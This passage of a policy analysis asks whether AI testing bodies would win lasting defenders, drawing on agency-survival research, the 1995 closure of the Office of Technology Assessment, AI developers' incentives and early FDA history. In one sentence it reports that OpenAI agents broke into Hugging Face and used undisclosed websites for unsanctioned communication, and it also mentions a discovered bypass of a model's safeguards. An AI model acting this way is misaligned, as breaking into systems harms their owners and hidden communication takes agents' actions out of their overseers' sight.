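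The data mostly fit, though they support the later decline in the hazard more strongly than the initial rise. In a smoothed graph, the hazard peaks at about five years and then declines unevenly. A more flexible version that estimates each year separately puts the peak at year two or year five, which do not differ significantly. The hazard is clearly lower in several later years (the ninth, tenth, thirteenth, fourteenth and sixteenth) than in the fifth. The difference between the first year and the fifth is only just significant at the 10% level, a looser standard than the usual 5%.

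Carpenter and Lewis also found that agencies are less likely to be closed when the federal deficit is large, even though politicians usually justify closures as a way to save money. They attribute this to the upfront costs of closing an agency. The government has to pay severance and move programs, and often has to buy off the agency's supporters with other spending. These costs would protect a large department better than a unit with a $10 million budget.

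The timing of the risk matters even when the total risk doesn't. Suppose that one group of 1,000 new bodies faces a steady hazard of 5% a year, while another group of 1,000 faces 8% a year for five years and 2% a year for the next five. The share still alive after *t* years is the product of the yearly survival chances:

(1 − *h*₁) × (1 − *h*₂) × … × (1 − *h*ₜ),

where *h*₁ is the hazard in the first year, *h*₂ in the second, and so on. After ten years the steady group has 0.95¹⁰, or 59.9%, of its members left, and the front-loaded group has 0.92⁵ × 0.98⁵, or 59.6%. Anyone who looked only at year ten would think that the groups had faced the same danger. But by year five, the steady group has lost 23% of its bodies and the front-loaded group 34%.

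Now suppose that defenders can halve the hazard from the day they organise.

| When defenders organise | Steady group alive after ten years | Front-loaded group alive after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 60% | 60% |
| Start of year six | 68% | 63% |
| Start of year three | 74% | 71% |
| Start of year one | 78% | 78% |

If the risk is highest in the early years, defenders who take five years to organise add only three percentage points to survival, because the agencies they protect are already fairly safe by then. The same defenders would have added eighteen points if they had been there from the start. Real hazards average less than 8% and decline less regularly, but the loss from organising late is probably still substantial.

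Research on laws gives a somewhat different picture. Patashnik told Grossmann that *Congress in Reverse*, a book by Jordan Ragusa and Nathaniel Birkhead, reports that a law's chance of repeal rises for about a decade after the president signs it. He sees this as consistent with the program studies, since all of them put the danger in the first decade. But for a body's supporters, a risk that peaks in year three is very different from one that is still rising in year nine. Ragusa and Birkhead also found that laws passed with votes from both parties are less likely to be repealed, which counts in favor of a codification bill with sponsors from both parties.

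### Investments that are hard to reverse

In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), Patashnik looked at what happened to major American reforms after they became law, including changes to taxes, farm subsidies, welfare and government purchasing. He argues that policies tend to last when companies or consumers make investments that pay off only if the policy continues, and when the policy weakens or divides its opponents. This material policy feedback takes time, which helps explain why older policies are safer.

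Airline deregulation gave companies a reason to defend it and weakened its opponents. The Civil Aeronautics Board had decided which routes each airline could fly and what fares it could charge. In the early 1970s, the Board seemed to exist mainly to run the industry as a cartel, according to *What Makes Reform Happen* (1983). Congress passed the law ending those controls in 1978. Airlines then rebuilt their networks around hubs where passengers change planes, and new carriers entered the market. Bringing back the old rules would have made many of those investments worthless. Some companies that had prospered under the old rules went bankrupt, which left fewer opponents to push for the rules' return.

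The Civil Aeronautics Board closed in 1985, even though it had been valuable to a small, rich and organised industry, the kind of group that Olson's argument implies should win. The airlines had supported the board because it protected them, and once it began to dismantle that protection in the mid-1970s, they had less reason to care whether it survived.

Congress passed the Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act in 1988 to protect people on Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older Americans, against very large medical bills. It repealed the act 16 months later, in 1989, according to the IBM Center for The Business of Government. Retirees had to pay for the new coverage themselves, and better-off retirees, many of whom already had similar coverage, had to pay more. Retirees could see the cost immediately, but most would not need the benefit for years, if ever. Hardly anyone had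 time to make an investment that depended on the act.

Patashnik and Zelizer call Medicare itself, which served the same people, a tremendous political success. Sympathetic and well-organised beneficiaries were therefore not enough to save the 1988 act. How the act treated them in its first year mattered more.

*How to sustain reforms* (Kelman 2008) reports Patashnik's mixed verdict on the federal purchasing reforms of the 1990s. The reforms abolished a special forum where companies that lost bids for government technology contracts could protest, which had provided work for lawyers. They won support from career officials and from technology companies new to government work. But the old interest groups remained, and the protest lawyers did not go bankrupt, as some of the old airlines did after deregulation.

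A policy can also survive while losing the parts that constrain people. Patashnik gives the example of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, which survived a decade of attacks. The popular rule against charging sick people higher premiums lasted, but Congress repealed a tax on expensive health plans and an independent board meant to restrain Medicare spending. Economists had considered these two of the most important measures for controlling costs, but few people could point to anything the board had done for them. Patashnik makes a similar point about public health rules that slightly reduce the spread of disease, which can have very large social benefits and still attract no coalition.

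His argument about investment needs a qualification, because money a company has already spent does not by itself give it a reason to defend anything. Suppose a developer has spent $4 million, which it cannot recover, on a secure facility where government testers can examine its models, and the facility costs $300,000 a year to run. If the tests help the developer win contracts that bring in $1 million a year in profit before the running cost, it would be $700,000 a year worse off without them and has a reason to protest if the testing body closes. If the tests bring in nothing, the closure saves it $300,000 a year.

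Even companies that benefit from regulation may defend a flawed version of it. *What Makes Reform Happen* notes that established firms that have already paid the initial cost of complying may come to prefer a system that holds back new competitors to one that is more balanced and effective.

Patashnik and Weaver (2020), in *Policy Analysis and Political Sustainability*, argue that before a policy passes, analysts should ask whether it is likely to strengthen or undermine its own support. Patashnik told Grossmann that one warning sign is a policy whose benefits are spread thinly while its early costs fall heavily on particular groups. Compulsory AI testing fits that description fairly well. Voluntary testing imposes lower costs but gives companies less reason to develop anything that depends on it.

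He advises making policies as permanent as possible, ideally for at least a decade, when their beneficiaries are unlikely to organise, and saving short expiry dates for policies whose beneficiaries will fight for renewal. H.R. 9363 would authorize the center's funding only through 2032, when the center turns nine. Congress often keeps funding programs after their authorization runs out, so the center could continue past that date, but supporters would have to ask for a renewal when it may still have few defenders.

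### Old agencies may have been strong from the start

The average hazard can decline even if no agency becomes safer, so the decline alone doesn't show that agencies gain defenders. In a hypothetical group of 100 new agencies, half are weak, with a 15% hazard every year, and half are strong, with a 1% hazard every year. The average hazard is 8% in the first year. By the start of the tenth year, about 12 weak agencies and 46 strong ones remain, and the average has fallen to just under 4%. It falls because more of the weak agencies have closed, even if nobody has organised, invested or lobbied to protect the rest.

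Both things are probably happening in the real data. Carpenter and Lewis acknowledge that the risk of termination could also peak early because the founding coalition dissolves after a few years and the agency then finds new supporters. They adjusted for changes in party control, which partly addresses this, but they had no measure of the groups that lobby for each agency, and neither did Lewis in his own study. These studies show when agencies die, but the evidence that defenders kept the others alive comes mainly from case studies like Patashnik's, in which he already knew which reforms had lasted.

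Carpenter and Lewis also suggest that organised groups could alert politicians when an agency fails, so politicians would hear about more failures at agencies with strong constituencies. For example, hospitals that rely on a testing office's seal would be among the first to complain if the office passed a dangerous product. In the learning model, those complaints bring the office closer to closure.

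## The Office of Technology Assessment: an expert body that Congress closed

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment by statute in 1972 and closed it in 1995 by ending its funding, even though it had supporters in both parties. By then, the office was long past the early years in which American agencies are most at risk of being closed.

### A research staff for committees

Before it created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972, Congress got much of its advice about technology from executive agencies, which were often asking it for money at the same time. Representative Chuck Mosher complained that Congress was "constantly outmanned and outgunned" by the agencies' experts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*. The office was meant to give Congress early notice of the benefits and harms that a technology might bring. Its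 roughly 750 reports and papers, on subjects from acid rain to missile defense, set out options without recommending one. By 1995 it had a budget of about $22 million and some 200 staff.

Only a committee chair, the office's board, or the director in consultation with the board could start a study. A committee's senior minority member could request one through the chair, but an ordinary member of Congress could not order one. The reports had a much wider readership. The office delivered them to Congress and the public at the same time, according to The Scientist's *Can the Office of Technology Assessment Be Privatized*, and the Government Printing Office sold 48,000 copies in 1980 alone.

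The board was meant to keep either party from controlling the office. It had six senators and six representatives, half from each party, and the chairmanship alternated between the chambers. The board set the office's policies and chose its director, but it did not decide the office's funding, and it depended on congressional leaders to appoint its members. According to the Congressional Research Service, the House did not formally appoint any members in 1995, though Amo Houghton, a New York Republican, served as chairman.

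### Three votes in the House and one in the Senate

Republicans won both chambers in November 1994 and started their spending cuts with Congress itself. Ron Packard, who managed the legislative spending bill in the House, called it important "in a symbolic sense", because it came to only 0.12% of the federal budget (Congressional Record, 1995). The House bill cut $155 million from the previous year's spending, and closing the Office of Technology Assessment accounted for about a seventh of that. The bill also eliminated the office that supplied flags flown over the Capitol and the special funds for the House barber shop and beauty shop.

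Connie Mack, Packard's counterpart in the Senate, held a hearing in May. According to *Pessimistic Outlook for Office of Technology Assessment* (1995), a bulletin from the American Institute of Physics, he praised the office's work but said that other bodies did some of the same research and that some of its topics were not strictly technological. Three senators from the board, Orrin Hatch, Charles Grassley and Edward Kennedy, testified for the office. Its director, Roger Herdman, offered to accept a smaller budget.

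The bill that reached the House floor on 21 June included no money for the office. Vic Fazio, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, proposed restoring its funding. Houghton's cheaper proposal would cut the budget to $15 million, eliminate about 50 of 190 jobs and move the office into the Congressional Research Service, a part of the Library of Congress that answers legislators' questions. The House chose Houghton's version over Fazio's by 228 to 201, then voted 214 to 213 against adding it to the bill. Democrats accused the Republican leadership of ignoring two members who were still trying to vote. After an uproar, described in AIP's *Office of Technology Assessment Survives First Vote* (1995), the leaders agreed to repeat the vote.

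On 22 June Houghton won, 220 to 204, even though Packard had just told the House that the Speaker, Newt Gingrich, strongly opposed the rescue. (The Congressional Research Service's history says that the amendment failed, but the Congressional Record's *Legislative Branch Appropriations Act, 1996* (1995) lists the votes by name.)

The Senate Appropriations Committee objected that the merger would harm the Congressional Research Service, and its own bill closed the office. Ernest Hollings, Hatch, Kennedy and three other senators tried to restore $15 million on the floor, but lost 54 to 45 on 20 July. A conference committee, made up temporarily of negotiators from both chambers, then had to settle the differences between the House and Senate. AIP's *Senate Votes to Terminate OTA* (1995) predicted that most of the House negotiators would come from Packard's subcommittee, and Packard had already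 promised to "fight to shut it down in conference". On 27 July the House negotiators agreed to close the office.

After that, a legislator who wanted to keep the office would have had to vote against the budget for the entire legislative branch. AIP thought President Clinton was unlikely to veto a bill about how Congress ran its own business. The office closed on 29 September.

The procedure favoured the opponents. The defenders Moe describes can save an institution by blocking a bill, but the office's defenders needed a majority in both chambers. They got one in the House. They also had to take the money from elsewhere in the bill, which gave other people a reason to oppose them. Packard said Houghton's amendment would take $16.5 million from the Library of Congress and stop it from cataloging a quarter of its new holdings. In the Senate, an opponent of the Hollings amendment said it would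 take another $7 million from the General Accounting Office, the auditor of federal spending, according to the Congressional Record.

### Who spoke for the office

Members of Congress did most of the defending. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Annual Report to the Congress* (1996), its last, credits every board member with defending the agency in public and in private. Herdman himself went to see at least one senator, as Sternberg reported in *OTA, Fighting For Its Life In Congress*, but he could hardly campaign publicly against Congress, his employer.

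AIP's reports on the hearing and the floor votes do not mention any company, trade association or union defending the office. Some may have lobbied quietly. But after the Senate vote, AIP still urged supporters to get constituents to contact their members of Congress, and warned that without visible public support a $15 million item could easily disappear.

Many people outside Congress knew the office well. In some years, as many as 1,500 experts and interested parties from universities, companies and state governments took part in its studies. Houghton said these advisers valued the experience, but few of them would have lost money when the office closed. Readers lost future reports but kept the old ones, which the office planned to issue on CD-ROM. Several European countries had copied the office, and visitors had come from about a third of the world's nations, but these visitors could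 not vote in congressional elections.

The American Folklife Center, an archive in the Library of Congress with about 12 staff, was much smaller than the technology office but had a better-placed supporter. Right after the vote on 22 June, the House debated taking $1.165 million from the center. John Spratt of South Carolina told the House that he had once voted against it without knowing what it was, and had returned to his office to a phone call from the chairman of its board, who lived in his district. He said he was now "a believer". The technology office's board consisted of legislators. The office also had an advisory council with ten members from the public, but Emilio Daddario, who had introduced the first bill to create the office, considered the council's role "ill-defined".

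### Why it lost

The political value of a visible cut explains why Republicans targeted the office, but it explains less about why the rescue failed. By Fazio's account, the House bill was $26 million below its spending limit, enough to cover the office's whole budget, and Houghton's version would have saved about a third of that budget anyway. The leaders seem to have wanted to abolish something. In Greenberg's *Pay Freeze and Staff Cuts Needed to Perfect Reformist Legislative Appropriation Bill* (1995), the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, praised the bill for eliminating offices it considered unnecessary. The General Accounting Office faced a much larger cut in dollars, a quarter of its $449 million budget, but nobody could present that as closing an agency.

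Complaints of bias went back to at least 1984, when the Heritage Foundation praised the office's quality controls but accused it of trying to discredit President Reagan's planned missile shield. Three outside analysts had advised the director not to withdraw the disputed study, although Heritage described them as unsympathetic to missile defense. Senator Jesse Helms was still attacking the office's work on the shield in 1988. These grievances probably made some Republicans less willing to help the office. But Hatch and Grassley, both conservatives who had served on its board, defended it, and Packard said that it had "done a good job". Packard and Mack may have privately distrusted the office despite their polite public remarks.

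It was fairer to criticize the office for being slow. Some studies took 18 months or more, and critics complained that the reports arrived after Congress had decided. This complaint also helps explain why so few legislators thought they needed the office, since a committee that passed its bill before the report arrived had managed without the office's help.

A useful comparison from the same House debate is the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates what legislation will cost. Congress had recently passed a law to discourage bills that impose costs on state and local governments, but a member could use it to object to such a bill only if the office put the nationwide cost at $50 million or more. Republicans William Clinger and Tom Davis argued that the law would be useless unless the office got more money to make these estimates. The office got an extra $1.1 million in a bill full of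 cuts, according to the Los Angeles Times (1995). Clinger and Davis could argue that a law they cared about would not work without the office, and did not have to argue that the office was excellent.

The technology office had no equivalent duty. Cato Unbound's *The Political Economy of Expertise* (2019) quotes the political scientist Bruce Bimber, who wrote that the office's contribution was "not as well formalized or institutionalized" as that of the other congressional agencies. Opponents could say that those agencies would do whatever work proved essential, and a legislator who liked the office's reports could believe that claim.

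The lack of dependents seems to best explain the defeat, provided that "dependents" includes people inside Congress. The evidence is not conclusive, because the margins were small. If five senators had switched sides, the Hollings amendment would have survived, and the office would have entered conference in a much stronger position. An industry that needed the office's reports might have persuaded five senators to switch.

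### What neutrality bought

The office had tried hard not to make enemies. According to Cato Unbound, an early director whose plans Congress disliked lasted less than a year. His successor, Jack Gibbons, kept the office from taking firm positions on policy. By 1991, a study by two think tanks, one of them conservative, had found that members of both parties considered the office highly credible.

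Bimber explains this strategy in *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996). Experts who work for a president answer only to him and have a strong incentive to tell him what he wants to hear. Those who work for Congress answer to two parties and dozens of committees, and are safer if they favour nobody, because today's minority may control their budget after the next election. Bimber's account challenges the common assumption that politics inevitably makes experts partisan. The quarrel over missile defense suggests that the office was right to be careful.

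But a neutral report that both sides can quote doesn't help either side to win. Houghton said the staff were proud when defenders and critics of the same policy cited their work, as happened with the North American Free Trade Agreement. Neither side would have been much weaker without the report. The 220 votes in the House suggest that the office had earned goodwill in both parties, but too few legislators cared enough to press their own leaders after the Senate vote.

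A more partisan office might have had more committed supporters, but it would probably have closed the first time they lost an election. The Congressional Budget Office suggests a better model. Like the OTA, it is nonpartisan, but both parties need its work to legislate. An AI testing body might have a similar role if some other decision, such as a government purchase, could not go ahead without its test results.

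### A law without an office

Congress never repealed the 1972 act. As of 2020 it was still in force, with detailed rules about the board, the director's pay and who could request a study, although the office had no staff or money. The codification bills for the US center would therefore give it a kind of protection that this office also had when it lost its funding. The surviving statute did make revival easier in principle, because Congress could reopen the office by funding it and appointing a new board.

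No attempt to revive the office has succeeded. In 2004 the House rejected, by 252 votes to 115, an amendment from Rush Holt to give Congress more scientific staff, according to AIP's *House Rejects Rep. Holt Amendment to Establish OTA-Capability* (2004). In 2019 the House passed a bill with $6 million for the office, but the final act left the money out. The same year, a study that Congress had commissioned from the National Academy of Public Administration did not evaluate a revival. Michael McCord, a member of the study panel, pointed out that for 25 years Congress had chosen not to restore the office, and questioned whether it would sustain one now. The office has found more advocates outside Congress since it closed, including the R Street Institute, in *Rebuilding a technology assessment office in Congress*, and the Bipartisan Policy Center, in *Congress Needs the Office of Technology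 Assessment*.

Some of the work moved to the General Accounting Office, which became the Government Accountability Office (GAO) in 2004. In 2001 Congress told GAO to spend up to $500,000 on a pilot technology assessment, and GAO reported the next year on using biometrics, such as fingerprints, at the border. Congress provided $2.5 million for such studies in 2008. By April 2020 GAO had published 16 assessments in about 18 years, while the Office of Technology Assessment had produced 51 reports in 1994 alone. The comparison is rough because the old office's output included shorter papers, but for most of that time Congress got much less of this work than before.

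GAO set up a dedicated science and technology team in 2019, with 49 staff and plans for as many as 140. The larger number would be close to the 143 permanent posts Congress had allowed the old office, though the new team also audits federal science programs. Washington Monthly's *How Congress Got Smart on Tech* (2023) predicted that the team would grow if committees came to rely on it.

Technology assessment for Congress resumed at GAO after a gap of about six years, though for a long time on a much smaller scale. Its position there is nearly the reverse of what it was at the Office of Technology Assessment. GAO is a large auditor that Congress needs for other reasons, and as of 2020 no statute specifically authorized its technology assessments. Congress had requested and funded them through instructions in the reports that accompany its annual spending bills.

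## What AI developers gain from government testing

Unlike the readers of the Office of Technology Assessment's reports, the companies that build frontier models have lobbyists, regular access to senior officials, and a great deal of money that depends on government decisions. They would be powerful defenders of a testing body if closing it harmed them. The evidence that it would is uneven, and much of it concerns testing in general more than the US center.

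### Credibility and secret knowledge

OpenAI and Anthropic signed testing agreements with the US center in 2024. Both companies had renegotiated the agreements by May 2026 to fit the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Including Google, Microsoft and xAI, five developers were then voluntarily giving the center early access to their models.

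Developers likely take part in testing partly to gain credibility. A bank, for example, has little reason to trust a developer's own word that its model is safe, and would find an outside tester's findings more convincing. OpenAI (2026) mentions in its policy agenda that it was among the first companies to sign agreements with both the US center and the UK institute. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expects developers to value being tested because it would mark them as important. He called this a "prestige kind of asset" in Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

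Developers can also cite government tests in their system cards, the documents they publish with a new model to describe its abilities and risks. But most of the tests they cite are British. Transformer found that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's card for its Mythos and Fable models each listed several vulnerabilities the UK institute had discovered and none from the US center. The US center may have found some too, since developers choose what to include and some findings may be too sensitive to publish.

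Government testers may also know things that a company cannot find out. Judging whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon may require classified information about such weapons. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a policy blueprint, lists classified intelligence, weapons expertise and secure computing among the federal capabilities that "no private company can replicate".

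The blueprint also asks the government to give the center access to classified computers and to direct the security agencies to lend it staff and data, which suggests that the center doesn't yet have enough of these. Most of the secret knowledge belongs to other agencies, and a developer could try to approach them directly if the center closed. But it would lose a convenient intermediary and would have to negotiate with several agencies at once.

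### Arguments for legislators and judges

California, New York and Illinois have passed their own laws on frontier AI safety, and developers would rather not comply with fifty different sets of rules. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, warned of a "patchwork" of state rules in a July post. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) argued that states should leave highly technical reviews to federal experts with access to classified systems. That argument is easier to make when such experts already test models. OpenAI wants Congress to preempt state laws on frontier risks once a comprehensive federal framework exists, with the center as its main institution.

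But Congress could preempt state laws by statute without keeping a testing body. OpenAI has also been seeking uniform rules another way, by lobbying states to pass similar laws. Lehane calls this "reverse federalism", and Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* describes it as a backup while federal legislation is stuck. As state laws become more alike, OpenAI has less need for the center to get uniform rules.

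Government tests might also help a developer in court. A company facing a negligence claim wants to show that it took reasonable care, and a test by government experts before release would be useful evidence. Developers show little sign of relying on this. OpenAI's blueprint opposes "blanket safe harbors" from liability, which leaves room for narrower ones. Lehane's July post comes slightly closer to this argument, since it presents the center as a way to prevent harm rather than rely mainly on accountability afterwards.

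A test record can also help the plaintiff. If government testers found a way around a model's safeguards and the company released the model unchanged, the plaintiff's lawyers could use the report against the company. A company that worries about lawsuits may therefore prefer private feedback to published results. The center has offered private feedback since the White House stopped its publications in June.

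### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) reports that the company received an export-control directive from the Commerce Department on 12 June 2026. The directive suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic. It did not give specific details of the government's security concern. To comply, Anthropic turned off both models for every customer.

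Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, but it disputed that a narrow weakness justified recalling a commercial product. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* cites a Wall Street Journal report that concerns Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised with the White House had prompted the letter.

The timing was bad for Anthropic, which had confidentially filed to go public only weeks earlier, at a valuation of more than $900 billion, as Fortune (2026) reported. Senior executives, including co-founder Tom Brown, negotiated with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and other officials. The government relaxed the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was back online the next day, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. OpenAI, hoping to avoid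 the same treatment, agreed to launch GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had vetted.

A testing body with known criteria and a fixed deadline could be very valuable to a company that fears another such letter. In July, Lehane wrote that the labs had learned the need for "a consistent and repeatable approach". Americans for Responsible Innovation, which is not a developer, also complained in its blueprint, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, that the administration was regularly preventing releases "based on unspecified criteria".

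The US center could not give Anthropic this protection, despite their agreement, because it had little say in the decision. GPT-5.6 is a little more encouraging. OpenAI released it to the public after negotiations and testing with the Commerce Department, though the center again had only a minor role. Developers need the White House to commit to a process, and a voluntary agreement with a small unit of NIST cannot provide that commitment.

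### What a firm would pay to keep testing voluntary

Suppose that an invented firm releases one major model a year. Government testing is worth $100 million a year to it, through extra sales and better safeguards, and each day of delay to a release costs it $10 million. If testing delays the release by *d* days, its yearly value to the firm in millions of dollars is

100 − 10*d*.

| Arrangement | Extra delay | Value to the firm |
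|---|---|---|
| No testing body | None | $0 |
| Voluntary testing | None | $100 million |
| Compulsory testing, mostly alongside the firm's own checks | 5 days | $50 million |
| Approval required after a 30-day wait | 30 days | −$200 million |

The firm would spend up to $100 million to save the voluntary body from closure. But giving that body approval power would cost the firm $300 million, so it would spend up to that much to prevent the change. If legislators offered only a body with approval power or no body, the firm would choose no body. A firm like this sincerely supports voluntary testing, but is also likely to be the main obstacle to strengthening it.

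The result depends on what happens without approval power. Say that the government sometimes freezes models without warning, that these freezes cost the firm *x* days of sales a year, and that only a formal approval process would end them. Approval is then worth

100 − 300 + 10*x*,

which exceeds the $100 million value of voluntary testing once *x* is above 30. One freeze as long as Anthropic's 18 days would not be enough to change the firm's mind. Two a year would cost it 36 days, making approval worth $160 million, and the firm should start asking for a regulator.

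A delay also costs a firm less when its rivals face the same delay. If $7 million of the $10 million it loses each day is sales that go to rivals, a 30-day wait that applies to everyone costs it only $90 million. Approval is then worth $10 million a year to the firm, even without any sudden freezes. Voluntary testing is worth more, but this is enough for the firm to prefer an approval body to nothing.

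### OpenAI in June and September

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, took much the same position as the invented firm when he visited Washington in early June. He planned to ask Congress for more money for the Commerce Department's testing and to oppose any requirement that the government approve AI models, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman to urge US lawmakers not to require AI model approvals* (2026). OpenAI was preparing to file for its own share sale, and Reuters noted that federal requirements could reduce the industry's profits if they slowed new releases.

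*Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes Altman's visit as effectively an argument for keeping testing voluntary. But OpenAI's blueprint, published the day before his meetings, asked Congress to make testing by the center compulsory for the most capable models once the center had enough expertise and capacity. The center would recommend changes, and the developer would publish the findings, explain its response and decide whether to release the model. If the center missed its legal deadline, the developer could go ahead without penalty.

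These terms resemble the compulsory testing in the third row of the table, with a limit on the delay. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, pointed out that such a requirement binds developers only as far as the center can keep up. A cynical developer would therefore want the center to stay underfunded. OpenAI asked for a well-funded center, with competitive salaries and a director who reports to a cabinet-level official. This counts in OpenAI's favor, although taxpayers would pay for it and a better-funded center would also finish its tests sooner.

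On 9 September OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules. By then, its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face, and Reuters had just reported that other OpenAI agents had used more than ten previously undisclosed websites for unsanctioned communication, according to The Standard. On testing, the announcement mostly repeated OpenAI's June position with more urgency. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported on 15 September that OpenAI was for the first time supporting a federal mandate for third-party assessment, as part of the FRONTIER Act, but its June blueprint had already called for annual independent audits.

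Some coverage also overstated what OpenAI was asking Congress to impose. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) listed compulsory evaluation "gates" before deployment among the requests. OpenAI's post, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), describes such a gate as the company's own internal practice for its Astra model.

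OpenAI did change its position in other ways. It backed a federal provision and four California bills, some of which it had previously declined to endorse, and called for shared standards on when AI development should slow or stop.

The audits fit the example well because an annual audit need not delay a release. OpenAI does not ask for government approval of new models in the September post. Its call for standards on slowing or stopping fits less well, since a real pause could hurt OpenAI far more than a 30-day review. OpenAI may be sincerely alarmed by its own models, or it may expect Congress to impose something worse after the summer's incidents. The post would be the same either way, so OpenAI's response to a bill with a compulsory wait, such as the 30 days in the American AI Security Act, would be more informative.

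The September post does not name the US center, which was central to the June and July proposals. The post endorses the June blueprint, so the omission may not mean much. But it also promises to develop industry standards with other labs "with or without government support", which suggests the company thinks it could do without the center.

### Other developers and other bodies

Three of the leading developers published proposals within about six weeks of each other, with different testers and different powers.

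| Proposal | Who would test | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2 June | The US center, and private assessors that it certifies | None |
| Anthropic, 10 June | A government agency, or private organisations that the government authorizes | Yes, for four kinds of severe risk |
| Google DeepMind, 14 July | A new standards body under federal oversight, with mostly industry funding | None at first, then a compulsory pass |

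Anthropic is the main counterexample to the claim that developers support only powerless testers. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the government should treat frontier models somewhat like airplanes. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he proposed mandatory third-party testing for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and giving the government power to block models that present unacceptable risks. He published this two days before the 12 June directive, so the directive cannot have prompted it.

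Anthropic has long favored stricter rules than its competitors have, and sincere concern is a reasonable explanation. But the company also has a self-interested reason to support Amodei's proposal, which includes protections against political favoritism. The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March, so the company already had reason to fear arbitrary treatment. Amodei would accept either public or private testers, so supporting his proposal does not require supporting the US center.

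*A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, by Hassabis, proposes a new body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American stockbrokers. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy explain that the brokerage industry pays for FINRA and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. Under Hassabis's proposal, developers would at first voluntarily share their models for up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading labs.

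Industry funding would free the testers from the annual appropriations that make the US center vulnerable, but it would make them depend on the companies they test. Hassabis told Axios that he wanted a board with an independent majority, which would reduce this problem but not remove it.

Hassabis's proposal mentions federal agencies and the national laboratories but gives the center no named role, even though setting standards and evaluating models are already among its core tasks, as NDTV pointed out. Peers reports in *Hassabis’ AI Standards Idea Gets Support* that Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, both praised the idea. Only six weeks earlier, Altman had been asking Congress to expand the center. Public praise for a rival's idea is easy to give, and Altman may want both bodies. But a company that depended on the center would probably have asked what work the center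 would still have once the new body existed.

Meta's position is less clear. It signed the 2024 letter supporting the center but was not among the five developers with testing agreements in May 2026, although Tom's Hardware described those five as every major American frontier lab. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in July that Mark Zuckerberg was working on a memo of his own.

Meta has also released many models with open weights, which anyone can download and run. A developer can't recall such a model once people have copies, so an order like the one against Anthropic would come too late. A government worried about an open model has to act before release, so developers of open models have more reason to fear approval power.

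Smaller firms have less to gain from testing and more to lose from compulsory rules. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers and security teams for a complicated certification process, while startups and open-source developers would face "a much steeper climb", as Axios put it. Hassabis and Lehane want to exempt models that are far from the frontier. An exemption would spare smaller firms the burden but leave them without test results to show their customers.

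OpenAI wants to stop federal agencies from buying products for sensitive work when those products rely on unevaluated frontier models. A startup that builds on an open model could then lose government customers because nobody had tested that model. OpenAI, whose models the center already tests, would have less competition for those contracts.

American developers may also benefit when the center tests foreign models. It has published assessments of Chinese open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, and an unfavorable result could help their American competitors. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, has argued that regulation should address security risks and not shield American companies from foreign competition.

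### Support for testing without loyalty to the center

Developers have supported testing much more than they have supported any particular tester. OpenAI has done the most for the US center, but on terms that leave release decisions with developers. Anthropic and Google DeepMind would accept a body that can stop a release, but neither company's proposal requires that body to be the US center. Developers can already get credibility from the UK institute, and they can try the security agencies for classified knowledge.

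AI developers might have more reason to defend the center if its closure forced them to replace something expensive, such as test results that customers or several foreign governments accepted. At present, the benefit they would find hardest to replace is probably the center's private feedback on unreleased models, which they kept receiving after the public reports stopped.

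## The Food and Drug Administration: how drug companies came to need approval

AI developers can release a model in the United States without the US center's consent, but a company that wants to sell a new medicine there must first get permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) by showing in clinical trials that the medicine is safe and works. Drug companies resisted these requirements for much of the twentieth century. But in 2023 hundreds of their executives signed a public letter defending the FDA's authority, and in 2025 many of them protested when the government dismissed thousands of FDA staff.

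### Four laws in 86 years

Helm's *Protecting Public Health from Outside the Physician's Office* divides the history of drug regulation into three stages, which dealt first with fraudulent labels, then safety, then effectiveness. A later law on fees changed who paid for the regulatory work.

The Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 let federal officials seize adulterated or mislabeled drugs and prosecute their makers. Labels had to disclose certain ingredients, including alcohol, morphine and cocaine. But nobody needed permission to sell a drug, so officials could act only once it was on the market. The makers of patent medicines, remedies with secret formulas, had opposed the law because disclosure threatened their sales. Once it passed, many manufacturers used it to promote their products by printing on the labels that they guaranteed them under the Act. Officials eventually ended the practice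 because buyers mistook the phrase for a government endorsement.

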